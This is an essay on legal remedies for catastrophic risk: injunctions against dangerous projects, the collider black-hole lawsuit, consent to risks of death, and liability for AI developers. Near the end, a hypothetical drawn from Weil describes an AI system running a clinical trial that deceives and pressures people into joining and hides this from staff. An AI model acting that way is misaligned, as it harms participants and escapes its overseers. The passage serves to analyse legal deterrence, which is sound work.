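| What the claimant must show | Preliminary injunction | Permanent injunction |
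|---|---|---|
| Legal claim | She will probably win | She has won |
| Harm | She is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order | She has suffered an irreparable injury, and money would not be an adequate remedy |
| Hardship | The balance between the two sides favours an order | The same |
| Public interest | The order serves it | The order does not harm it |

An injury is irreparable if money cannot compensate for it. The villager can easily show that the injury she fears is irreparable, because it is death, but it is much harder for her to show that she is likely to die.

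### Winning a case without getting an injunction

The four-part test for permanent injunctions comes from a patent dispute, *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange owned a patent on a method for private individuals to sell goods online. It had licensed the patent to other companies but could not agree on terms with eBay. A jury found that eBay had infringed the patent and owed damages, but the trial judge refused an injunction. An appeals court reversed him, following its rule that the winner of a patent case gets an injunction unless the circumstances are exceptional. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule and told judges to apply the four-part test in every case.

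A patent owner who wins an infringement suit but gets no injunction can no longer refuse to let the infringer use the invention. The infringer can continue if it pays, as the cement company did in *Boomer*, so the patent is now protected by a liability rule instead of a property rule.

Boudreaux (2025) argues in *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions* that the Supreme Court confused injunctions granted before trial with those granted after it. Asking about irreparable harm makes sense before trial, when the judge is trying to keep things as they are until she can decide. After trial, courts traditionally asked only whether money would be an adequate remedy. The *eBay* test adds irreparable injury as a separate requirement, even though an injury is irreparable because money cannot repair it. Judges have struggled to give the extra requirement a meaning, and some have taken "irreparable"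 to mean "significant".

This causes the most trouble in environmental cases, where people usually want a violation to stop and have little interest in damages. A federal court can now find that a company is breaking an environmental law and still let it continue. Boudreaux contrasts this with Laycock's 1990 study of several hundred cases, in which Laycock found that injunctions were the standard remedy in environmental lawsuits because money cannot replace clean air or a lost species.

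Boudreaux also points to *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), in which the Supreme Court halted a dam that would have wiped out the only known population of a small fish, the snail darter. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had already given endangered species the highest priority, so judges had no mandate to weigh the fish against the dam. Congress exempted the dam the following year. Boudreaux wants courts to presume that anyone violating an environmental statute should face an injunction, unless there are compelling national reasons against it.

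Judges have long defended their discretion by arguing that an automatic order can be pointless or unjust. In *Hecht v. Bowles* (1944), a Washington department store had unintentionally broken wartime price controls. The trial judge found that an injunction would not make the store comply any better, and the Supreme Court held that he didn't have to grant one. Boudreaux's presumption could allow for such cases, but it would not help the villager if the dam complied with every statute, and she would still depend on a judge's discretion.

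### Possible harm and likely harm

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups sued the U.S. Navy over 14 training exercises off southern California. The groups said the Navy's sonar could deafen or injure whales and dolphins. They argued that the Navy should first have prepared an environmental impact statement, a detailed study that federal law requires before major government projects.

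The trial judge let the exercises go ahead under six restrictions, and the Navy challenged two. One required the Navy to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, compared with the Navy's own limit of 200. The other required it to reduce the sonar's power in water conditions that help submarines hide. An appeals court upheld both restrictions, reasoning that people with a strong legal claim need only show a possibility of irreparable harm.

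The Supreme Court called that standard "too lenient" and required irreparable harm to be likely. The stricter standard did not decide the case, because the trial judge had found irreparable harm nearly certain and the majority held that the public interest in training sailors to find enemy submarines would outweigh it.

The majority also required the people asking for protection to show that harm was likely, but did not hold the Navy's predictions to the same standard. The Navy's own study had forecast 564 physical injuries to marine mammals, though the Navy said that it had erred on the side of caution and that 40 years of exercises there had produced no documented injury. The appeals court had dismissed the Navy's fears for its training as speculative. Chief Justice Roberts replied that the burden of an injunction is almost always speculative, and he deferred to the officers' forecasts.

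Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that injunctions are meant to be flexible and that courts have long used a sliding scale, on which a very strong legal claim can make up for a lower likelihood of harm. She did not think the majority had abolished that scale.

Taken literally, the requirement of likely harm does not depend on how bad the harm would be. Suppose a builder's trench has a 90% chance of killing a neighbour's 300-year-old oak, and a dam has a 1% chance of collapsing before trial and drowning 5,000 people. Only the neighbour can show likely irreparable harm, although the dam would kill 50 people on average. The majority remarked that the Navy was not starting a new kind of activity with completely unknown effects. A later court could use that remark to treat a new technology differently, but the majority did not explain how.

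*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) discusses an older federal decision that took nearly the opposite approach. In *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), a Kentucky railway sued a mining company that was removing the coal pillars holding up a mountainside. Equal numbers of experts testified that this was dangerous and that it was safe. The trial judge refused an injunction because money could pay for damaged track, and a landslide would kill people only if it coincided with a passing train. The appeals court accepted that such a disaster was unlikely but reversed him, declaring that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

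No court could apply that sentence to every activity that endangers life, since running trains does too. American courts rarely forbid carelessness itself. One reason is that tort law generally requires harm. Johnson adds that pedestrians do not know in advance which driver to sue. Police and safety regulations usually deal with the danger instead. *Harris Stanley Coal* was unusual because the railway could name the company creating the danger and the stretch of track at risk below.

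### An iron ore plant and a chemical landfill

In the early 1970s, the Reserve Mining Company was discharging about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior from its iron ore plant at Silver Bay, Minnesota. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, which got into the drinking water of Duluth. Doctors knew that inhaling asbestos could cause cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking it could. In April 1974, a trial judge ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once, which would have closed it.

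An appeals court suspended that order, and in *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975) it gave the company reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land. The judges could not say that the fibres would more likely than not make people ill. But federal law let them act against pollution that endangered health, and they held that this covered potential harm that doctors had good reason to worry about.

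The court therefore used the uncertainty to choose the remedy. It found the danger serious enough to justify ending the discharge, but not putting about 3,000 people out of work immediately. As a result of this compromise, the company kept discharging waste into the lake until 1980.

*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) concerned a landfill for toxic chemicals on 130 acres in and beside a small Illinois village, above an abandoned coal mine. SCA buried cyanide, arsenic, mercury and PCBs there in trenches, mostly in steel drums. The state's environmental agency had issued permits for all of this. According to the Illinois Supreme Court, the company's representatives had told the village board that they would not bury toxic materials at the site.

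The trial lasted 104 days. A mining engineer testified that the ground was sinking into the old mine about half a mile away and would sink under the landfill too. He had poured green dye into a crack in a field, and it reached a trench ten feet away within 25 minutes. One of the company's own experts had found soil up to 700 times as permeable as the state's suggested limit. A biochemist predicted that leaking chemicals would mix and might explode, though he could not give the exact reaction or say when it would happen. The company's experts denied that any of this was a serious danger.

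The trial judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up everything it had buried, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order. It said that a court may forbid an activity that will "highly probably" cause a nuisance, and need not wait for the chemicals to escape. It gave little weight to the permits because the state agency had relied on the company's inaccurate data. The federal environmental agency warned that digging up the drums could itself cause leaks, fires and explosions. The court answered that the villagers had given some of the same dangers as reasons for closing the site.

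The landfill was already a nuisance, which weakens the case as support for purely preventive injunctions. Trucks had spilled toxic liquids on the main street, and residents complained of dust and of fumes that burned their eyes. The court noted that only the most serious damage was still to come.

Justice Ryan agreed with the result but objected to requiring a high probability of harm in every case. He argued that the more serious the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before a court may act. Otherwise, someone engaged in an extremely hazardous activity could continue until a whole community was on the brink of disaster.

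Ryan did not give a formula, but a court could apply his approach by comparing the expected harm with the cost of stopping the activity. Suppose closing a site costs $10 million. If an accident would do $20 million of harm, closure is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident is above 50%. If it would do $1 billion of harm, a chance above 1% is enough. This approach handles the dam and the oak much better than a rule that harm must always be likely, but it works only if a court can roughly estimate both the probability and the harm.

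### The lawsuit to save the Earth

In 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the border between France and Switzerland. They feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, has immunity from lawsuits in both countries under treaties with them. Sancho and Wagner therefore sued the U.S. Department of Energy, which had helped fund the project, and argued that it should have prepared an environmental impact statement.

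Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the American contribution was too small for that law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in the political process. An appeals court agreed in 2010 that the case could not proceed, because a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury that entitled anyone to sue, and because the American government did not control CERN. Even if Sancho and Wagner had won, the law would have required only a pause while officials wrote the statement.

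No judge therefore had to decide whether the collider was safe, so Johnson, a law professor, worked through how one could have done so. American judges normally screen expert evidence by asking, among other things, whether anyone can test the theory behind it and whether most scientists in the field accept that theory. Here, the plaintiffs wanted to stop the experiment that would have tested the theory, and they complained that the whole field had misjudged the danger of its own work.

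### Why multiplying does not help

Courts sometimes judge a precaution by comparing its cost with the expected loss (probability times loss). Suppose losing the Earth would be an infinite loss. If the probability, *P*, is exactly zero, Johnson takes the expected loss to be zero, and the collider may run. If *P* is one in a trillion, the expected loss is infinite, and no benefit could justify running it. Two physicists who studied the danger for CERN concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could describe either value of *P*.

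The physicist Stephen Hawking said the collider was vital if the human race was not to stagnate and eventually die out. If a court gives that claim any chance of being right, stopping the collider has an infinite expected loss too, and the court can't decide by comparing expected losses.

A finite figure avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which figure the court picks. Judge Richard Posner had estimated the costs and benefits of an earlier American collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth. He assumed that the total chance of disaster over ten years was one in a million. Johnson replaced some of Posner's figures with others he thought equally defensible. The last two rows of this table apply Posner's probability and benefits to the larger losses that Johnson calculated.

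| How to value the loss | Loss | Expected loss | Benefit of the collider after its running costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's figures, based on $50,000 a life | $500 trillion | $500 million | $400 million | Loses $100 million |
| Johnson's variation, based on $35,000 a life | $180 trillion | $180 million | $1.3 billion | Gains $1.1 billion |
| $5 million for each person alive | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion | $400 million | Loses almost $30 billion |
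| $129,000 for each year of human life until the Sun destroys the Earth | $3.9 septillion | $3.9 quintillion | $400 million | Loses $3.9 quintillion |

Posner admitted that he had plucked his estimate of the scientific benefits "out of the air", and a modest change to it helped turn a loss into a gain. The expected losses in the table differ by a factor of more than 20 billion, although the probability is the same in every row.

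The probability is no firmer. Johnson draws on a paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who pointed out that an expert's estimate holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability of disaster is

*P*(disaster) = *P*(sound) × *P*(disaster if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(disaster if flawed).

Suppose an expert puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Journals in the life sciences retract about 6.3 of every 100,000 papers, and that rate can serve as the chance that the expert's argument is flawed. If a flawed argument means a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the overall probability is about one in 16 million, more than 60 times the expert's figure. If it means a one-in-a-million chance, the overall probability is barely above one in a billion. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because a mistake in a safety argument does not make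 a safe machine dangerous. Ord and his colleagues give a good reason to distrust very small probabilities, but a court cannot use their formula to get a better estimate.

### Judging the scientists instead of the physics

Johnson proposed that a judge who cannot check the physics should consider how far to trust the people who did. The judge would ask whether the underlying theory is new and still changing, and whether the work is likely to contain errors in its calculations, observations or assumptions. She would also ask whether the scientists' culture discourages doubt, and whether those who assessed the danger had a stake in the answer. Serious problems on any of these points could justify an injunction. Courts already compare witnesses' accounts and look for conflicts of interest, and they can force an organisation to hand over its internal documents.

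The collider did badly on several of these points. In 1999, physicists said that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes. Two years later, theorists showed that the new collider might. Physicists then argued that any black holes would evaporate, until a leading expert questioned that too. By 2008, they argued that black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on the black hole danger had a connection with CERN.

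Earlier safety studies had contained mistakes. Three theorists at CERN concluded that the American collider could safely run for 500 million years. The physicist Adrian Kent later showed that their calculations were consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth over that period. Another team found that, on one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was below one in 5,000. It called this "a comfortable margin of error", though people who are not physicists might have disagreed. The team revised its paper after Kent objected.

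A judge can use Johnson's questions to decide whether an assurance deserves trust, but not to estimate how likely the disaster is. A biased scientist can be right, and almost everyone who understands a new technology works on it. If conflicts of interest and fast-changing theory were enough for an injunction, opponents could stop nearly any frontier research. Johnson recognised that frivolous objectors might exploit the courts. He thought the odds of disaster were slim and did not say whether a judge should have stopped the collider. It began colliding particles in 2009, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

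His approach seems more useful for deciding on a short delay than on a ban. Kent wanted general agreement in advance on how much risk is acceptable, then serious research into whether an experiment stays within that limit, with experts who have no stake in the experiment joining the debate. Another physicist, Francesco Calogero, suggested having one team assess the danger objectively and another try to prove that the experiment is dangerous. A judge who distrusted CERN's assurances could have ordered a pause for such a review. The balance of hardships would have favoured a pause more strongly than closing the collider, because a pause would have burdened CERN far less. But somebody would still have had to decide, at the end of the review, whether the remaining doubt was acceptable.

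### Could a court stop an AI developer?

Johnson listed artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might lead to a real doomsday case in court. A plaintiff who sued an American AI company to stop it from training or releasing a model would avoid one difficulty that Sancho and Wagner faced, because the company has no treaty immunity. The plaintiff could also obtain the company's internal safety tests and ask its staff under oath whether anyone had discouraged them from raising doubts.

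She would still need to show that her fear was more than speculative. To get a preliminary injunction under *Winter*, she would have to show that irreparable harm was likely before trial. Evidence of a 1% chance of catastrophe would not meet that test as written. Ryan's approach would help her, but he was writing about Illinois nuisance law, and no federal court has to follow him.

Waiting for a full trial might make a plaintiff's case pointless. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can copy them and no court can retrieve the copies. This is a good reason to delay publication until independent experts have tested the model.

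An order against training is harder to justify because it would bind only the company the plaintiff sued. If a rival could build a similar model a few months later, the company could argue that stopping it would not prevent the catastrophe. The judge could not answer that argument by pausing the whole industry, since most of its companies would not be parties to the case.

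## May people consent to a risk of death, for themselves or for others?

Someone who sues to stop a dangerous dam may have neighbours who want it because they need the jobs or the electricity. An inalienability rule would prevent those neighbours from accepting the danger, however much the operator offered them.

### Why forbid an exchange that both sides want?

The most familiar reason to ban a sale is that it harms third parties. If Taney sells his land to Chase, a polluter, the sale harms Taney's neighbours, who are too numerous to organise and pay him not to sell. The state could tax such sales by the amount of the harm. But if the tax would be so high that no polluter would buy, Calabresi and Melamed thought the state should ban the sales rather than waste effort calculating the tax.

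Some third parties may suffer merely from knowing that other people have sold themselves into slavery or died after selling a kidney. Calabresi and Melamed called such harms "moralisms". No court can put an acceptable figure on this distress, so the state must either ignore it or forbid the sale.

People may also want to bind themselves in advance. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so he could not give in to the Sirens, and citizens may adopt a bill of rights for a similar reason. Calabresi and Melamed distinguished this "self paternalism" from true paternalism, in which other people decide they know better than someone what is good for him, as adults do with children.

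Finally, a ban redistributes wealth. If nobody may sell babies, couples who adopt without paying gain, and parents who would have sold a baby lose.

Calabresi and Melamed warned that the other reasons for forbidding a sale can be used to conceal a wish to benefit a particular group. Suppose a town forbids its citizens to sell their right to clean water because, it says, they will be happier in the long run with clean beaches. The ban may serve to preserve a resort for the very wealthy, while the townspeople lose the jobs that a chemical factory would have brought. People on a hill who want to forbid a dam for the good of those in the valley deserve the same suspicion.

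A legislature has many options between a free market in risk and a total ban. In *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985), the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman distinguished restrictions on who may hold an entitlement, what the holder may or must do with it, and whether the holder may sell it or give it away. In most countries, people may give away a kidney but not sell it, and may neither sell nor give away their vote. For dangerous activities, a legislature could allow only trained adults to handle explosives, cap the dose of radiation that any worker may accept, or let people volunteer for a dangerous experiment but not be paid for it.

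In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin discussed things that people may give but should not sell. She argued that some things, such as children and sexual intimacy, are so closely bound up with who a person is that treating them as goods with a price damages our idea of a person. She also saw that a ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. A woman poor enough to consider selling something so personal will still be poor after the state forbids the sale. The same is true of a man who takes dangerous work because he has no safer offer.

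### Waiving a right and giving it up

The American founders called the right to life "unalienable". Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, argued that an inalienable right to life does not rule out valid consent to die, because a person can waive a right on one occasion and still have it. For example, a landowner who invites a stranger onto her land waives her right to keep him out only for that visit.

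Feinberg illustrated the difference with two invented cases. In the first, the men of a community may join an annual rite in which they hunt one another in a forest for an hour with knives, clubs and bows. Each player releases the others from their duty not to kill him, but only for that hour. In the second, a man signs a contract that gives someone else the power to kill him at any time, in return for a large payment to a third party. He might live to old age if the other person is kind, but he has no claim to mercy.

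Under the contract a person gives up the right permanently, and in the hunt she gives it up for an hour. Feinberg contrasted both with a weaker, more familiar waiver, which a person can withdraw whenever she changes her mind. He thought voluntary euthanasia required only this weaker waiver, so a person could choose euthanasia and still have an inalienable right to life until she died.

Wolfe (2018) replied that the very word "unalienable" in the Declaration of Independence counts against killing people who consent. McConnell (2000), in *Inalienable Rights*, holds that even the holder's consent does not justify others in encroaching on an inalienable right, but denies that the inalienability of the right to life makes voluntary euthanasia wrong.

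The law already uses something close to Feinberg's weaker waiver. In *Limited Inalienability Rules*, Porat and Sugarman (2019) recommend a compromise between a property rule and a ban on transfer. People may transfer an entitlement, but they can always take it back without penalty and cannot sign away that power.

Consent to a risk differs from consent to the harm. A steeplejack who accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal fall has not agreed to die, and if he slips he still wants his colleagues to catch him. He can also quit at any time. Calabresi and Melamed mentioned a different kind of deal, in which a man accepts a high price for one chance in three of having to give his heart to a rich man who needs a transplant. Nobody would pay him if he could back out after losing the draw, so he has to give up the right to change his mind. That makes the deal much more like Feinberg's contract than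 like dangerous work.

A person can withdraw consent to a risk only while the risk can still be avoided. A steeplejack can refuse to climb, but changing his mind will not help once he is falling. Someone who has swallowed a poison that might kill her has agreed only to a risk, yet withdrawing her consent can no longer protect her.

### What courts let people accept

In *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court considered a form that Hugo Tunkl had signed when he entered a charitable research hospital in Los Angeles in 1956. The form released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, provided that it had chosen them carefully. Tunkl was in great pain, sedated and probably unable to read, but a jury found that he knew or should have known what the form meant. He sued over the alleged negligence of two doctors, and after he died his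 widow continued the case.

The court held that the release was invalid even if Tunkl had understood it. Justice Tobriner listed features that make such a clause suspect. The state regulates that kind of business, and the business offers the public something many people cannot do without and has far more bargaining power than they do. It uses a standard form with no option to pay more for protection against carelessness, and it has the customer under its control. The court found all of these features in Tunkl's case. But it also said that no public policy stops people from privately and voluntarily taking on a risk for something in return.

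Tunkl could still have agreed to a dangerous operation. A property rule protected his right to accept or refuse surgery, but he could not sell his claim to damages for a surgeon's carelessness. That claim gives the hospital a reason to take care once the patient can no longer control what happens to him.

A ban on clauses that waive patients' negligence claims has a cost, as Calabresi and Melamed noted of similar clauses in product sales. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year, and its carelessness causes one of them $500,000 of harm. Under the ban, each patient may pay $500 more. The injured patient can recover the $500,000, while the other 999 pay for protection they turn out not to need. Some of them might have preferred to waive their claims and pay less, but they had no such choice.

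Fine-print waivers raise the same problem outside hospitals. Radin (2017), in *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, argues that firms use standard contracts to trade away rights that ought to stay outside the market. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a California case in which a cyclist signed a release before a ride, hit a pothole and suffered a brain injury. Two lower courts relied on *Tunkl* to uphold the release in favour of the City of Oakland, but the California Supreme Court reversed them.

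Criminal courts have had to decide whether consent can make it lawful to injure someone. In *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard appeals from men convicted of wounding others during sadomasochistic sex. The people they injured had consented, and none suffered permanent injury. The judges upheld the convictions by three votes to two.

Lord Templeman, in the majority, accepted that consent makes some injuries lawful, such as those from surgery, tattooing and boxing. But English courts had long rejected consent as a defence to duelling or bare-knuckle prize-fights. In earlier centuries nobody could consent to being maimed, because it deprived the king of a fighting man. Templeman distinguished violence incidental to an activity from violence inflicted to indulge cruelty. He also thought that the encounters were unpredictably dangerous,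 and that the consent of some of the young men was doubtful or worthless.

The Student Lawyer, a website for law students, argues that the majority decided the case on social utility, because they saw some value in surgery and boxing but none in the conduct before them. One of the judges spoke of a "perverted and depraved sexual desire". In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, that is a moralism, and it is hard to reconcile with the judges' concern for safety, since boxing can cause permanent brain damage. Doubts about whether the young men truly consented are a better reason for the decision, but they would justify checking consent more carefully rather than ignoring it.

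English courts have been more willing to accept consent to a risk of harm than consent to deliberate harm. In *R v Dica* (2004), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man who had infected two women with HIV through unprotected sex. It held that a person can consent to the risk of infection, but not to deliberate infection.

Researchers sometimes infect volunteers deliberately. In Cuba in 1900, the army doctor Walter Reed offered volunteers $100 in gold to take part in experiments on yellow fever, and another $100 if they caught it. Their contract stated that the experiments endangered their lives, and that they were certain to be exposed to the disease if they stayed on the island. In 2021, a team led by Imperial College London paid 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29 about £4,500 each to have the coronavirus put into their noses. About half became infected, and none fell seriously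 ill.

Volunteers in medical research keep certain rights whatever they sign. Resnik and Parasidis (2013) explain in *Waiving legal rights in research* that American regulations forbid consent forms that waive a volunteer's legal rights. *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010) cites several codes that let volunteers leave a study at any time. In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, Chwang objects that barring volunteers from waiving this right is sometimes too strict, because people should usually be free to waive their rights and paternalism is a poor reason to stop them.

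Infection trials give Chwang's view some support because of the risk to others, not for the volunteer's own good. A volunteer carrying a dangerous virus may stop giving blood samples, but if he leaves quarantine he endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

### Probability, purpose or payment?

| Activity | Danger to the person who consents | Purpose | May he or she receive payment? | Does consent make it lawful? |
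|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major heart surgery | Sometimes a large chance of death | Saving the patient | Does not arise | Yes |
| Boxing | Small chance of death, larger chance of brain damage | Sport | Yes | Yes |
| Infection trial | Usually a very small chance of death | Medical knowledge | Yes | Yes, if regulators approve |
| Giving a kidney | Certain injury, small chance of death | Saving someone else | Not in most countries | Yes |
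| Wounding in *Brown* | Certain injury, none of it permanent | Sexual pleasure | Did not arise | No |
| One chance in three of giving up one's heart | One-in-three chance of death | Saving someone else | No | No |

The probability of death matters, but it does not fully explain these results. A patient may accept a 40% chance of dying in surgery if he will probably die without it, while the men in *Brown* ran a much smaller risk and their consent was no defence. Even so, Porat and Sugarman observe that people cannot sell their right not to be exposed to highly life-threatening conditions, and no ethics committee would approve a trial expected to kill a third of its volunteers.

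Payment explains the ban on selling kidneys but not the other rules, since boxers and trial volunteers may be paid to accept danger and nobody in *Brown* was paid. Purpose explains the most, because courts generally accept consent to a danger that comes with an activity they consider worthwhile, as long as the danger is not out of proportion to it. This gives judges a great deal of power over people who may disagree with them about what is worthwhile. The law lets a climber decide whether to attempt Everest, which carries roughly a 1% chance of death, though many people consider the climb pointless.

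### A danger that nobody can accept alone

A climber may choose to risk her life because the danger is largely her own. Feinberg defended such choices, but *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes him as limiting them to a realm "where the interests of others are not directly involved". Nobody can accept the risk of a pandemic, a nuclear war or a burst dam only for herself, because these disasters also endanger other people.

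Suppose 10,000 people live below a proposed dam that has a small chance of drowning them all. The valley has 7,000 adults, and 5,000 of them vote for the dam. That is 71% of the adults but only half of the people in danger, because the other 3,000 people are children. If the dam stands for 100 years and 120 babies are born in the valley each year, another 12,000 people will live with the danger. Even if nobody moves in, the 5,000 who agreed will be less than a quarter of the 22,000 people exposed.

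Each of the 5,000 may have the right to risk her own life, but this does not give them a collective right to risk anyone else's, because their combined consent is not the consent of the 2,000 adults who refused.

### Can a majority consent for those who refuse?

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that people who form a political community agree to let the majority decide. But he argued, as First Things' *Suicide and the Alienated Life* recounts, that people cannot consent to give anyone else arbitrary power over their lives, because they do not have that power themselves. Samuel Adams, whom Feinberg quotes, likewise called it absurd to suppose that people renounce their essential rights when they enter a society whose purpose is to protect those rights.

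On this view, a government can't claim that its citizens have authorised it to risk their lives however it likes. The view allows some public risks but requires the government to show that it is using its power to protect people, and winning an election does not by itself show that.

The dissenters have not consented merely by staying in the valley, either. David Hume compared this idea of tacit consent to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A family that can afford to move has a little more choice than Hume's passenger, but nobody can move away from a danger to the whole world.

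Defenders of democratic authorisation need not claim that dissenters consent. They can argue instead that a decision is unavoidable, because refusing to build a dam, for example, also exposes people to floods. If one objector could block the dam, her view would count for more than everyone else's. A vote gives each adult an equal say, and those who lose can campaign to reverse the decision.

This is a strong argument for letting a public body decide, but a vote can still be unfair. If 50,000 people on the hills get cheap electricity and 10,000 in the valley bear the danger, the valley will lose every time. People downstream in another country may have no vote. In ordinary politics, defeat is easier to accept because the losers have a chance to reverse the decision later, but they lose that chance if a disaster kills them. A majority's permission resembles Feinberg's revocable waiver only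 while the activity can still be stopped.

Calabresi and Melamed observed that giving a man an inalienable right to be free is much like giving the public a property right to keep him free. The public can surrender that right by changing the law, although this is difficult in practice. An inalienability rule against a catastrophic risk therefore takes the decision away from individuals, but a later majority can still permit the risk.

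### Who consents for a child?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that when a patient lacks the capacity to decide, authority can pass to a proxy or to instructions the patient left earlier. Parents normally decide for their children.

A proxy usually has less power to accept a risk for someone else than a person has to accept it for herself. A mother may join an infection trial, but she can't volunteer her six-year-old for a trial that carries a serious risk of death and would benefit only other people. American regulations allow research that offers a child no direct benefit only when the risk is minimal or slightly above minimal. The mother may still choose a dangerous operation that is her child's best chance of survival, and she may drive him to school, which carries a small risk of death.

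If a government acts as a proxy for the valley's 3,000 children, it should therefore ask how the dam benefits them. Protecting them from floods could justify a small risk, but providing cheaper electricity to factories elsewhere could not, even if every parent in the valley had voted for the dam.

### People who do not exist yet

Calabresi and Melamed briefly suggested that society might forbid people to sell their right to clean air because later generations could face a hazardous environment that they were "powerless to reverse". But they counted this as a harm to people alive now, who are hurt by expecting it. If the present generation stopped caring, that reason for a ban would disappear, although the danger to its descendants would be the same. A rule that protects future people for their own sake therefore needs a different justification.

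Nobody can ask future people which risks they would accept, but perhaps a risk to them is permissible if they would agree to it under fair conditions. Doctors rely on a similar kind of hypothetical consent when they treat an unconscious patient who will die without immediate help.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, a buyer cannot insist on that price on Tuesday, after the man has learned what it is worth. Hypothetical consent also cannot override the refusal of someone who is awake. The objection is less damaging for future people, who have not refused, but it means the argument rests on what is fair to them, not on any permission they gave.

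It is also hard to say what they would agree to. Suppose a new technology would add one year to everyone's life but has a 1% chance of killing everyone immediately. If people have 40 years left on average, accepting it raises their expected remaining life to 40.59 years (99% of 41). The economist John Harsanyi thought people who did not know their own place in society would choose whatever gave them the best average result, so on these figures they would accept. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would guard against the worst outcome, so they would refuse. People who disagree about whether to take the risk will disagree in the same way about what a fair-minded person would choose.

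The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. If the technology kills everyone, those later generations will never exist, and it is unclear whether people who never exist have a claim that anyone could waive. Because consent cannot settle the matter, an objection to human extinction on their behalf has to appeal to the value of the lives they would have had.

Derek Parfit found a related difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a community chooses a cheap energy policy and buries its nuclear waste. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. But the policy changed who met whom and when they had children, so these people would never have been born under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the choice did not make them worse off, and Parfit suggested that they might waive any right it had violated.

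That seems too generous to the community. In Feinberg's sense, a waiver is something a person does to release others from a duty, and being glad to exist does not release anyone. For example, a man whose parents met because of a war can be glad to be alive without having permitted the war.

The present generation does not have to leave the future free of danger, which would be impossible, but it can choose dangers that its successors will be able to refuse. People who no longer want a dam can drain the reservoir, provided that the dam has not yet failed and they have been told about its defects. They would have much less choice about buried waste, and none about an engineered virus that had already spread.

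## Can liability for damages control catastrophic risk from AI?

An AI company cannot ask everyone in the world for consent before it releases a powerful model. Some legal scholars would therefore let companies take the risk and make them pay for any harm, as under rule two. But no company could pay for a catastrophe, and the worst ones would leave nobody to sue it. To get around this, Weil (2024) proposed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that when a smaller accident reveals a danger, the court should also charge the company for the catastrophe it had risked.

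### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil, a law professor, proposes holding AI developers strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. He would add punitive damages when an accident could easily have been a catastrophe.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from the staff. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 for the harm from the drug.

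An award of $2 billion makes the company bear the whole risk only if using such a system always leads to a lawsuit like this one. If it led to such a lawsuit one time in ten, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The award therefore has to be larger when lawsuits are rarer. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, Weil allowed for this by spreading the expected harm of a catastrophe across the cases in which a company could pay.

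Suppose that releasing a model carries these two risks:

| | Chance | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller accident | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 trillion | $10 million |

A company worth $100 billion that owed only ordinary damages would expect to pay $200,000, or about 2% of the expected harm, because a catastrophe could cost it no more than it owns. To make it bear the catastrophic risk too, the court has to collect the missing $10 million through lawsuits that have only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening:

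punitive damages = $10 million ÷ 0.001 = $10 billion.

The victims of the smaller accident would then receive about 100 times what they had lost, while the people whom the catastrophe would have killed would get nothing for the danger they had faced. The award protects them only if the prospect of paying it makes the company more careful.

### Would a court award $10 billion?

An American court would be very unlikely to award $10 billion on these facts today. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which Weil admits plaintiffs could seldom prove after an AI accident. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement.

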